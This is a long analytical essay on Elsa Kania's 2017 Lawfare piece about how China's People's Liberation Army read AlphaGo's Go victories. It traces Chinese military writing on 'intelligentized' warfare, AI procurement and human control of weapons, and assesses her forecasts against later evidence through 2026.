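# Elsa Kania's "AlphaGo and Beyond" and the Debate over Chinese Military AI

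## What does the essay argue, and what was new in it?

Elsa Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* is a ten-paragraph essay on how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, interpreted a computer program's victories at the board game Go. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published it on 5 June 2017. Kania writes that PLA strategists took the victories as evidence that artificial intelligence could do part of a commander's work, and that they expected a new, "intelligentized" form of war to follow. She reports some of this from Chinese sources, infers some, and speculates about the rest, usually marking the speculation with "could" or "might".

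Kania was then an analyst of Chinese military technology who had worked at the Pentagon, the security company FireEye and the Long Term Strategy Group, a defense consultancy. She was also co-founding a research venture, according to the author note in *数字化* ("digitalization"), a longer, footnoted version of the essay that The Strategy Bridge published on 8 June.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese terms

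Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The game was long difficult for computers because there are far too many possible continuations to search and because it is hard to tell who is ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* how their program AlphaGo dealt with both difficulties. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated how good a position was. The team trained these networks on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. A search procedure combined the two networks with simulated continuations of the game. The program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

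In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, taking the first game by half a point. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then retired it from competition, as Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* on the last day of the match.

The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases called mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Informatized warfare is war in which information technology and networks decide the outcome. For example, a drone finds a ship, a data link sends the ship's position to a missile battery, and an officer gives the order to fire.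 In intelligentized warfare, AI would matter as much as information technology does in informatized warfare, so software might sort the sensor reports, propose plans and perhaps choose among them.

Kania uses both terms in the Lawfare essay without defining them. She had explained the difference in March in *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, published in The National Interest. She wrote that the first Gulf War had shown the PLA how far behind it was in information technology, and that its thinkers now expected AI to replace information technology as the dominant technology. The English word was partly her own choice, since the Chinese term could also be translated as "smart", as Kania (2017) pointed out in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, her February testimony to a congressional commission.

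### The argument in its own order

Kania starts with the awkwardness of the match in Wuzhen, where a foreign program beat China's best player in his own country and censors forbade websites to stream the games live. She quotes an instruction that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". Quartz had printed the same words during the match, from a leak on a site that tracks Chinese censorship, but could not establish who had issued them. The ban itself is well attested, even though this wording is not. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that they had been told of the ban by word of mouth, and Mcdonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, reported that few people in China could watch.

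Kania is guessing at the motive when she writes that the decision "could reflect the sensitivity of Google itself". Google had shut its Chinese search engine in 2010 and was now trying to return to China. Fortune (2017) also treated the match, which Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company watched alongside Chinese officials, as part of that effort. The details reported in Quartz fit her guess better than they fit wounded pride. One journalist was ordered not to mention Google's name and another could not write about its products, but several streaming sites reproduced the moves on their own boards during the first game. Censors who wanted to hide the defeat would presumably have stopped that too.

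She then writes that recent advances in Chinese AI have shown China's ability to keep pace with the United States, "or perhaps even overtake" it. She points to Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and some start-ups, and to the number of Chinese papers published and cited, which had already passed the American figure. The figures are reported fact, but the step from them to overtaking is her inference. In a footnote to her February testimony, she had warned that the quality of the two countries' research was difficult to compare, but this warning does not appear in the Lawfare essay. She grants that AlphaGo was, for the time being, a showpiece of "U.S. AI". That gives the United States generous credit, since DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner.

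Kania stops hedging when she turns to the state's intentions. She says China's leaders want a "dominant position in AI" and lists what they had set up by then: several national science plans, a deep learning laboratory headed by Baidu, and a "mega-project" called AI 2.0 with both economic and national security uses. The plans existed, and her interpretation of them as a bid for dominance is plausible.

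The essay does not reach the PLA's own plans until its sixth paragraph, which introduces Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission. Kania reports his view that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization" and that AI would change equipment, ways of operating and the generation of combat power enough to bring about a military revolution. The Strategy Bridge version cites a PLA Daily article of 7 March 2017 as the source. Kania uses Liu's forecast to support a larger claim, that the PLA "at the highest levels" recognizes this transformation and intends to exploit it. One general's view is weak evidence for that, especially when his job was to promote military research. She then speculates that the PLA "might have a unique opportunity" because it could draw on private companies through military-civil integration,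 the policy of sharing technology between civilian firms, universities and the armed forces (most writers now call it military-civil fusion).

In the line that people remember, Kania then writes that the PLA has usually learned from other countries' wars, but that its current thinking on AI "has, in fact, been influenced not by a war but by a game". Her evidence is that Lee Sedol's defeat led the PLA to hold high-level seminars and symposiums. Those meetings are reported, but her claim that the match "appears to have captured the PLA's imagination" is an inference, as she acknowledges.

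This passage in Lawfare omits an American influence that Kania names in each of her other pieces from that spring. That influence was the Third Offset, the Pentagon's strategy from 2014 of keeping its lead through AI, robotics and human-machine teams. Her March article mentions it one paragraph after the sentence about the game. Without it, the game looks like the sole cause. But her testimony cites a January 2016 PLA Daily article on the coming "intelligentization" revolution, published two months before Lee Sedol lost.

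Kania opens with Ke Jie's match at Wuzhen, but the military reaction she describes was to Lee Sedol's defeat the year before. She cites no Chinese officer on the Wuzhen match.

According to Kania, the strategists saw in the game AI's potential for "an integral role in command decision-making", that is, in judging a situation, comparing plans and choosing one. AlphaGo's successes "are considered a turning point" because they demonstrated strategizing "comparable to that required in warfare". Kania does not say in Lawfare who considers them so, but she cites sources for nearly the same sentence in two related texts. Her testimony cites Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a war-gaming specialist, and her article in The Strategy Bridge cites another writer, Yuan Yi, so at least two PLA authors hold this view. The comparison with warfare is open to question. A program can practice Go against itself for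 millions of games because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, conditions that no commander has. Kania herself calls AlphaGo "narrow AI", built for one task, but expects its techniques to spread anyway.

The boldest idea in the essay comes from "certain PLA thinkers", who foresee a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Kania writes that keeping humans "in the loop", where a person approves each action of a weapon, "could become a liability, rather than an asset", and that AI "could necessarily take on a greater role in command and control". It is hard to tell whether she is paraphrasing these thinkers or extrapolating from their forecast, and "could necessarily" leaves it unclear whether the greater role for AI is possible or inevitable. When she footnotes the singularity elsewhere, she cites only one article,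 by Chen Hanghui in March 2016.

Kania ends by asking whether the PLA's approach to autonomous weapons would differ from the American one, including on meaningful human control. She also asks how the competition would affect strategic stability, meaning each side's confidence that the other has no reason to strike first. She calls these questions "for the time being, unanswerable" and recommends only further analysis and talks between the two countries.

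### Four expectations

Later events can bear on four things in the essay. Kania put no date on any of them.

1. China may match or overtake the United States in AI. She names no yardstick except the count of papers, so the answer depends on what one measures.
2. The PLA will draw on civilian AI. In Lawfare this is an opportunity it "might" have. Contracts with private firms would show that it was trying, and equipment in the hands of units would show that it had succeeded.
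3. AI will enter command. This covers everything from software that helps a staff officer compare plans to a machine that picks the plan, and the modest end of that range is much easier to satisfy than the other.
4. The PLA may care less than the US military about keeping humans in the loop. In Lawfare this is barely an expectation at all, since Kania only asks whether the two will differ.

Kania went further on the last point elsewhere. In the March article she wrote that worries about the human in the loop "appear to be less prevalent in the PLA's writings" than in American debates. In The Strategy Bridge she gave reasons. PLA commanders keep authority to themselves and use information technology to bypass subordinates and direct small units, a practice called "skip-echelon command". A leadership that distrusts its own officers and tends to see war as a science might come to prefer a machine's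 judgment to theirs. But commanders who are unwilling to delegate to their officers may also be unwilling to delegate to software.

### What was new

English readers could have met nearly all of this earlier, most of it from Kania. On 3 February 2017 the New York Times ran a long report on China's intelligent weapons by John Markoff and Matthew Rosenberg. They wrote that the United States "no longer has a strategic monopoly" on the technology, as quoted the next day in Electronic Design's *China looks to compete with U.S. on artificial intelligence* (2017). Three weeks later, Kania testified at *China's Advanced Weapons*, a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. She cited their article as one of several recent Western reports and gave it as her reason for concentrating on the military side. She was not the only witness on the subject, and shared a panel about counterspace,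 unmanned and AI weapons with Todd Harrison and Kevin Pollpeter, analysts at two other research organizations.

The testimony already contains the core of the Lawfare essay, some of it nearly word for word. It includes the passage on keeping pace and perhaps overtaking, with the same six companies in the same order, as well as the sentence on AlphaGo as a turning point and the idea of a battlefield singularity. The earlier of Kania's two articles in The National Interest, *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, reuses the passage on keeping pace and mentions AlphaGo only in passing. "Not by a war but by a game" and the question about human control first appear in the March article. The Lawfare essay was the fourth time she had presented the material in fifteen weeks.

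Kania's wording of the singularity claim changed slightly each time, so no single verb is a reliable guide to it. In February, she wrote that the demands of speed "could result" in a singularity, and in March that they "are expected to result" in one. On 5 June, she wrote that certain PLA thinkers anticipate that intelligentization "will result" in a trend towards it. On 8 June, in The Strategy Bridge, she wrote that they anticipate that it "could" do so. She cited the same 2016 article in February and on 8 June.

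Some of the Lawfare text was new. Kania added the Wuzhen match, the censorship story and remarks by Liu Guozhi that postdate the testimony. She also sharpened her point about humans in the loop by calling them a possible liability. The new ending, which suited Lawfare's readership, discusses law, norms and strategic stability and asks for talks with Beijing, whereas her earlier pieces end with Chinese capabilities and what they mean for the United States.

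The shorter Lawfare text names one Chinese officer, Liu, and no Chinese publication. It omits Kania's strongest evidence, a 2016 article in the Party journal *Qiushi* in which the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of what AI could do for operational command. Because an official body wrote it under its own name, the article supports her claim about "the highest levels" far better than one general's forecast does. She had cited it in February and did so again on 8 June, in the thirty-one notes to The Strategy Bridge version. Anyone who wants to know what the officers themselves had written has to start from those notes. In November, Kania (2017) expanded the argument into a full report, *Battlefield Singularity*.

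## What had Chinese officers written, and did AlphaGo change their thinking?

Kania's article in The Strategy Bridge and her November report cite more than a dozen Chinese military writings from 2015 to 2017. These writings support her claim that AlphaGo impressed the PLA, especially people who worked on command. But Chinese officers had described an "intelligentized" stage of military development before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the idea did not come from the game.

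### Before the match

In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin wrote in *China Military Science* that China's "information revolution" was passing through three stages, which he called "digitalization", "networkization" and "intelligentization". Wang directed the informatization department of what was then the PLA's General Staff Department. The journal belongs to the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission. Kania used Wang's three terms, which predate the match, as the Chinese title of her article in The Strategy Bridge. Wang presented intelligentization as a stage of the information revolution, a smaller claim than that of later writers, who expected a new form of war.

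Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, went further in "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn", an article Kania had cited in her testimony. PLA Daily printed it on January 28, 2016, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the European champion. According to Kania, Pang had been writing about intelligentized warfare since at least the early 2000s, when he published a book on it. She cites the article as evidence of how closely PLA researchers followed the Third Offset.

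The PLA was also already working on software for commanders. In December 2015, People's Daily profiled Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology who was building what the headline called an "external brain" for command and control. Kania (2019) noted in *Learning without Fighting* that the PLA was using expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, in the 1980s and 1990s.

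### After the match

Lee Sedol lost the last game of his match against AlphaGo on 15 March 2016. Three days later, the PLA's news site, China Military Online, published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen's article is Kania's source for the battlefield "singularity". The term was fashionable at the time, and *The Singularity Arrives* (2016), an essay about the match in a Chinese science journal, opens by complaining about the hype around the word.

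Chen's forecast, as Kania summarizes it in November, is milder than the passage in Lawfare suggests. Commanders who could no longer stay in the loop for individual combat decisions would move "on the loop", where they would supervise, could step in, and would keep the final authority. Machines would do most of the fighting while humans planned, administered and commanded.

On 2 April, the editors of *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command decision-making. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Kania mentions several high-level workshops but names only this one. She relies heavily on the summary, citing it in at least five notes of the November report, including as a source for the PLA's fear of a "generational gap"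 between its forces and the American military.

The Joint Staff Department's article in *Qiushi* followed on 15 August. The department wrote it in response to Xi Jinping's April visit to the PLA's new joint operations command center, and it was mainly about how to build a joint command system. The department also cited AlphaGo's victory, wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" for planning and decision support, and recommended big data and cloud computing.

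In January 2017, Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, published "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?" on China Military Online. Kania cites the article for its comparison between AlphaGo's strategizing and a commander's, and for the view that AI might surpass the human mind. Liu Guozhi made his forecast in March, while attending the annual session of the National People's Congress as a delegate. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. But he also expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to remove the human. None of Kania's quotations from Liu mention AlphaGo.

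Zhu Qichao, a professor at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, commented on the Wuzhen match in English the day before the Lawfare essay appeared. Zhu's China Daily article, *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017), opened with Ke Jie's defeat and mostly discussed AI's dangers. Zhu expected AI to make wars "more precise, quicker and crueler", with a greater threat to civilians, and warned that an enemy could use malware to corrupt an AI system until it killed innocent people. After a disaster, investigators might have to decide whether to blame the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander. Zhu recommended talks between think tanks, cooperation on matters such as disaster warning, and an international law on AI weapons. Zhu also wrote that AI "may never replace human ingenuity"; the wording is "will never" in a longer version,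 Sixth Tone's *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution*.

Zhu's caution in China Daily was probably not just a performance for the paper's foreign readers, since similar worries about civilians and responsibility appear in later Chinese-language articles. Zhu had been more enthusiastic in PLA Daily that January, though, in an article with two co-authors titled "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare".

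### What the game changed

The main evidence for Kania's causal claim is the workshop and the *Qiushi* article. Military academics from three leading institutions met to discuss what a Go match meant for command, and a few months later the staff department responsible for joint operations cited the same match in the Party's main journal. Both are much stronger evidence than an analyst's guess about what captured the PLA's imagination.

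Wang had used the term and Pang had described the revolution before the AlphaGo match, so the PLA did not first learn from AlphaGo that AI would transform war. The Third Offset strategy is at least as plausible a cause of any change in its thinking. Ding (2018) writes in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the Chinese military responded to that strategy by revising its modernization plans to invest more in AI.

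PLA writers also studied an older American program, Deep Green, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the 2000s. Its software was meant to help a commander decide faster than the enemy could react during a battle, by generating possible courses of action, comparing them and predicting the effects of each decision. This is much closer to what PLA writers wanted from AI than a Go program is. Hu Xiaofeng, the war-gaming specialist, analyzed Deep Green at length in a lecture in July 2016, so an officer thinking about AI and command that summer had an American military model to study as well as a game. The lecture came four months after the match, however, so it cannot show that Deep Green influenced the PLA first.

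AlphaGo did give people who already wanted AI in command an example that any officer could understand, and it probably helped persuade the Joint Staff Department to listen to them. Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, make a similar point about China as a whole in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War*. They write that the match turned AI from a specialist field into a public topic. The top leadership took longer to adopt the new vocabulary. When Xi visited the command center in April 2016, five weeks after Lee's defeat, he told officers to study how to win "informatized" wars, as Guo (2016) reported in the Global Times. He called for faster "military intelligentization" at the Party congress in October 2017.

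### Is Go like war?

Three days after the Lawfare essay, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared Go to war in PLA Daily. In the translation that Kania quotes, they wrote that "the board may be likened to the battlefield" and the player to the commander. Both player and commander must plan several steps ahead against an opponent who is doing the same, but AlphaGo's success depended on features of Go that war lacks.

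AlphaGo could estimate who was ahead because it had complete information about the position. A commander relies on reports, some of which are late, wrong or planted by the enemy. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming acknowledged this problem in March 2017, when he recommended using big data to overcome the "fog of war". But hidden information has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it looked. Within three years of the Lee match, programs had beaten leading professionals at poker and at StarCraft, a video game in which players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing.

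Go's fixed rules matter more. AlphaGo could compute exactly what the board would look like after any move it considered, and the rules settled who had won at the end of a game. It could search ahead and learn from results only because both were certain. A commander who orders an attack does not know whether the missiles will hit or whether a third country will join the war, and the two sides may never agree on who won. Even war games, which simplify all this, differ from Go because the sides are unequal, chance plays a part and single decisions carry high risks, according to *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

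AlphaGo practiced by playing real games of Go against itself. Military software can practice in millions of simulated battles, but it learns to win the simulation, even where the designers were wrong about the weapons or the enemy. China has little recent combat experience with which to correct such errors because, as Kania points out in her 2019 article, it has not fought a war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979. She suggested in 2017 that the PLA might struggle to collect and share data even on its own forces. Hsieh (2021), a Taiwanese defense analyst, argues in *From Chess to Warfighting* that developers must prove their AI in computer war games before it can assist real commanders. That is a sensible minimum, but a program could pass this test and still fail in a war that the game's designers did not foresee.

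Chinese writers raised several of these limits themselves. *The Singularity Arrives* notes that AI had surpassed people only in a few fields with clear goals and rules. Zhu's warning about malware points to another difference between Go and war, since a Go player cannot win by interfering with how the opponent thinks. In September 2017, two authors on China Military Online called for "cool thinking" about AI and warned that it was not "all powerful". Hu Xiaofeng published an article that year on the difficulties of moving from AlphaGo to war games. Later PLA writers added that AI performs badly with corrupted data and in situations it was not built for. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science asked for common formats so that military databases could be combined.

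### The "Sputnik moment"

A broader version of the causal claim is that AlphaGo's victory was a "Sputnik moment" for the whole Chinese government. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the shock led the United States to spend heavily on science and found new agencies, including DARPA's predecessor. Ding, citing a 2017 article by the journalist Paul Mozur, attributes the phrase to two professors who had advised on the AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to the professors, the victory made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once.

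The two advisers were in a good position to know, but this is their recollection, reported in the press more than a year after the match, and people who helped with a plan may want its origin to sound dramatic.

Ding calls the match "one turning point", but most of his evidence points to a gradual build-up. He argues that Chinese AI planning began before the 2017 plan, and he traces its main elements to a 2006 science program under which the state funded sixteen large projects and promoted domestic innovation. Two industrial programs relevant to AI, Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, date from 2015. Kania notes that the head of Baidu was also lobbying that year for a national "China Brain" project. Four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, but they had probably begun drafting it before the match.

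The "mega-projects" are the best test of whether AlphaGo caused a Sputnik-style alarm in the Chinese government. In July 2016, the government announced fifteen of them for the period to 2030, and AI was not on the list. Officials added it in February 2017, eleven months after the match. An alarmed government would presumably have moved faster.

Public excitement is easier to demonstrate. According to figures Ding cites, searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. Another large spike came in October, when the Obama administration published the first of its reports on AI.

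Ding does not independently confirm the military reaction, because his account of the workshop comes from Kania's testimony, which he cites. He also misdates two AlphaGo matches. At one point he puts the victory over Lee in February 2016, and he puts the match with Ke Jie in May 2016, a year early.

### What signed articles reveal about policy

PLA Daily prints both official statements and signed articles by officers and military academics. A signed article shows that an idea is in circulation and that the editors consider it acceptable, but not that commanders agree with it, let alone that anyone has paid for a weapon based on it. The author may also have an interest in promoting the idea. Kania thought that the PLA's services might use "intelligentization" to compete with each other for funding.

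By that standard, the Joint Staff Department's article matters most, followed by Liu's remarks. Chen Hanghui and Yuan Yi held research or teaching posts and could not commit the PLA to anything.

Kania was more careful about this in November than she had been in June. She changed her claim that the PLA "recognizes" the coming transformation at the highest levels to say that it "appears to recognize" it, and wrote in a footnote that the PLA "does not appear to have a formal, official strategy for AI". The PLA academics she had talked to, including some from the National Defense University, knew the concept of intelligentization, and a few were starting to teach it. But she saw no agreed body of ideas, and she thought it unlikely that the PLA had reached a consensus on taking humans out of the loop. She also acknowledged that she could not determine from open sources how good the PLA's command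 software was or what research it was keeping secret.

A larger sample from the following years supports her caution. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), colleagues at the American research organization CNA, examined 52 Chinese articles on the subject. Kevin Pollpeter had shared the panel with Kania at the February 2017 hearing. The articles were published between October 2017 and December 2020, 69% of them in PLA Daily. Most authors did not define intelligent warfare, and those who discussed it did not agree on a definition. Jia and Wang, writing in the same period, expected AI to make units more intelligent but not to turn informatized war into a new form of war.

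Most of the writers in the CNA survey wanted people to remain in command, above all at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical combat. Some appealed to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Only a minority thought that speed and complexity would eventually force humans out, so the most striking idea in the Lawfare essay, at least in its strong form, is marginal in the Chinese debate. However, the survey begins four months after the essay, and it draws on newspaper articles that use the official vocabulary, which are unlikely to include people who reject it.

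Kania had suggested in The Strategy Bridge that PLA leaders might turn to AI because they distrust their own officers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also looked for this motive. The PLA is open about that distrust and has a slogan, the "five incapables", for officers who cannot judge a situation or make a decision. Yet none of the 52 articles proposed AI as the remedy. The closest example Kania cites is a July 2017 article suggesting that AI could help small, scattered units with their missions, ideological work and psychological counseling.

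## Has the Chinese military developed as the essay expected?

By December 2026 the PLA had moved partly in the direction Kania described, though the evidence is weakest for her boldest claims. Chinese AI companies trail the American leaders by a few months. The PLA buys AI from private firms and wants a lot of software for its commanders. Nobody has shown from public sources that the PLA lets a machine make a commander's decisions, and writers in PLA Daily repeatedly insist that it should not.

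### Keeping pace with the United States

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in language models by comparing models that anyone can download with the best models that companies offer only as a service. For each downloadable model, Raschka calculated how many days earlier a service-only model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the best downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Neither figure covers models that companies in either country have not released.

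The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. These comparisons of single sites and companies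 somewhat overstate the difference between the countries, because Chinese developers have also trained models on American chips.

Kania's forecast that China would keep pace has held up well for AI models. She also thought China might pull ahead. It has not done so in models, although it leads in some narrower fields, such as facial recognition.

A lag of three or four months in Chinese models matters little to an army. Many of the PLA's AI purchases allow three to six months for delivery, so a unit could lose more time waiting for delivery than it loses to the lag. The shortage of chips is a more serious handicap because it limits how many copies of a model the PLA could run at once and how much simulated combat it could use to train new ones.

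### Buying from civilian companies

In her November report, Kania gave examples of how the PLA could benefit from private firms. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had held a license to do business with the PLA since 2014. Li Deyi, who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and developed self-driving cars, was also a major general at an institute that had helped build the PLA's command platform. But she wrote that the PLA had tended to prefer the state defense industry, and that private companies had trouble meeting its standards.

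CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) analyzed 343 AI contracts, about one in two hundred of the more than 66,000 procurement records in its sample. Of the seven kinds of AI it covered, buyers purchased command systems and automated targeting software least often.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), the later and larger count, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners, 338 of which won at least twice. Close to three-quarters of these repeat winners were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions among the repeat winners. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010.

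Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers, however, were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while the military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues put the increase at 16%.

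The study has two weaknesses that bear on Kania's expectation. The authors classified companies using self-reported information, and they think many of the "nontraditional" ones almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. They also had no access to classified contracts, which presumably go more often to the old state firms. So private companies' share of the PLA's AI business is probably smaller than the study's figures.

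Commercial language models have reached the defense industry too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle running on a model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company, and that a dozen PLA procurement notices that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Downloadable models suit an army well because it can run them on a closed network without sending data to the company that made them. But Norinco was offering the vehicle to the PLA, and the launch does not show that any unit uses it.

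The PLA has tried to use civilian AI and has signed contracts with hundreds of firms for it. It is not publicly known how much of what it bought has reached combat units. The opportunity was not as "unique" as Kania thought it might be. In November she expected some American technology companies to refuse military work, but the Pentagon's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, the Maven Smart System, also comes from a private company, Palantir.

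### AI in command

Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentization" in October 2017. In its July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and acknowledged that the PLA had not yet finished mechanization, the first of its three phases. Xi was still describing an intelligent military as a goal on 30 July 2026, when he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", as Varma (2026) reported from Xinhua in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

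An early result seemed to support the idea of a machine commander. In September 2017, a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat teams of human war-gamers 7 to 1 in a national final at the PLA's National Defense University, as Kania reported that November. If the score counts separate games, the program was very likely better at the game, because two equally good sides would produce a result that favorable to it only about once in 28 matches.

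A program can win a computer war game without being better than people at command. In the game, the software settles every engagement by its own formulas, and every unit receives its orders and carries them out as far as the rules allow. A program can also give orders to dozens of units in the time a human team takes to discuss one. That helps when time is short, but it has little to do with judgment. Kania's account doesn't include the scenario or the time limits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the margin came from speed.

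The contest is more directly relevant to training. Hu Xiaofeng, the war-gaming specialist, wanted an artificial "Blue Force", the PLA's name for the mock enemy in its exercises. A program that beats good human players is useful for that whether or not it could run a real campaign. An army with so little combat experience has particular reason to want a demanding opponent.

The best recent evidence on command comes from what the PLA has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems, software that gathers information and suggests what to do. One request was for a tool that would use news and other public data to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. Another was for help with operational planning in response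 to "major international and domestic events". Others concerned targeting, combining intelligence from several sources, and detecting American ships and submarines.

The requests also cover drones. When Kania wrote, the state company CETC had just flown 119 small drones in formation, beating its own record of 67. One later request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. That is much closer to military use than a demonstration flight, but the request does not show that the military obtained such a system.

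Probasco and colleagues found no orders for major weapons among the documents. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, from which the authors infer that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. Their evidence is hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the authors withhold references to individual requests. Command software was among the rarest purchases in CSET's first study, from 2021, but is a prominent theme in the new one. This may reflect a real change in demand or only the two studies' different methods and kinds of document.

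Chinese officers continue to argue for a larger role for AI in command. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on two new articles in *China Military Science*, the journal that had summarized the AlphaGo workshop ten years earlier. In one, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, which is close to the boldest reading of Kania's essay. In the other, a group of military academics recommended that humans and machines decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. This is close to the most modest reading of the essay.

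### What stands in the way

Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024 and found Chinese experts openly worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors and networks, and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Kania had already reported the data problem in 2017.

Software does not fix the weaknesses of the organization that uses it. For *Peace Disease*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States and five Asian and Pacific countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect it to have trouble in a major war with joint operations and with "dynamic targeting" (finding and hitting targets not planned for in advance). AI ought to help most with dynamic targeting, so either the new tools have not reached enough units or they have not yet made enough difference.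 The authors set out to find weaknesses, but they stress that China has improved in almost every area.

Two of their findings pose particular problems for using AI in command. Every sizable PLA unit has a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues think this could slow decisions in combat. Using AI to produce a plan in seconds saves little time if two people then have to agree on it. The researchers also report falsified training certificates, maintenance records and proficiency reports. Software that relies on such records will recommend sending units that are not ready and firing weapons that do not work.

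### Human control

In November, Kania gave mixed answers on whether the PLA would care less than the American military about keeping humans in the loop. She wrote in the summary of her report that the PLA might be less averse to removing them to gain an advantage. In the body, she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, because its thinkers, including Liu Guozhi, valued combining human and machine, and because it likes to centralize control. For example, the Central Military Commission kept direct control of missiles and the space and cyber forces.

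Later evidence favors her second answer, at least in official language. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases about AI and command. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision or the responsibility to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Their usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for the risks of war.

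Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so this increase means that writers on the subject insisted on human authority only slightly more often than before. But if the PLA were preparing its readers for machines in command, one would expect these writers to insist on human authority less often. Lim treats the phrases as the PLA's institutional position, not as proof of what officers believe.

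The same officers have meanwhile been purged. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to the same distrust, and Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weak officers. Kania's 2017 guess about this motive therefore has more support now than when Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for evidence of it. But this does not show that Xi wants machines to make the decisions. People still have to choose the software, install it and supply its data, and if Xi distrusts his generals, he also has reason to distrust the systems their staffs run.

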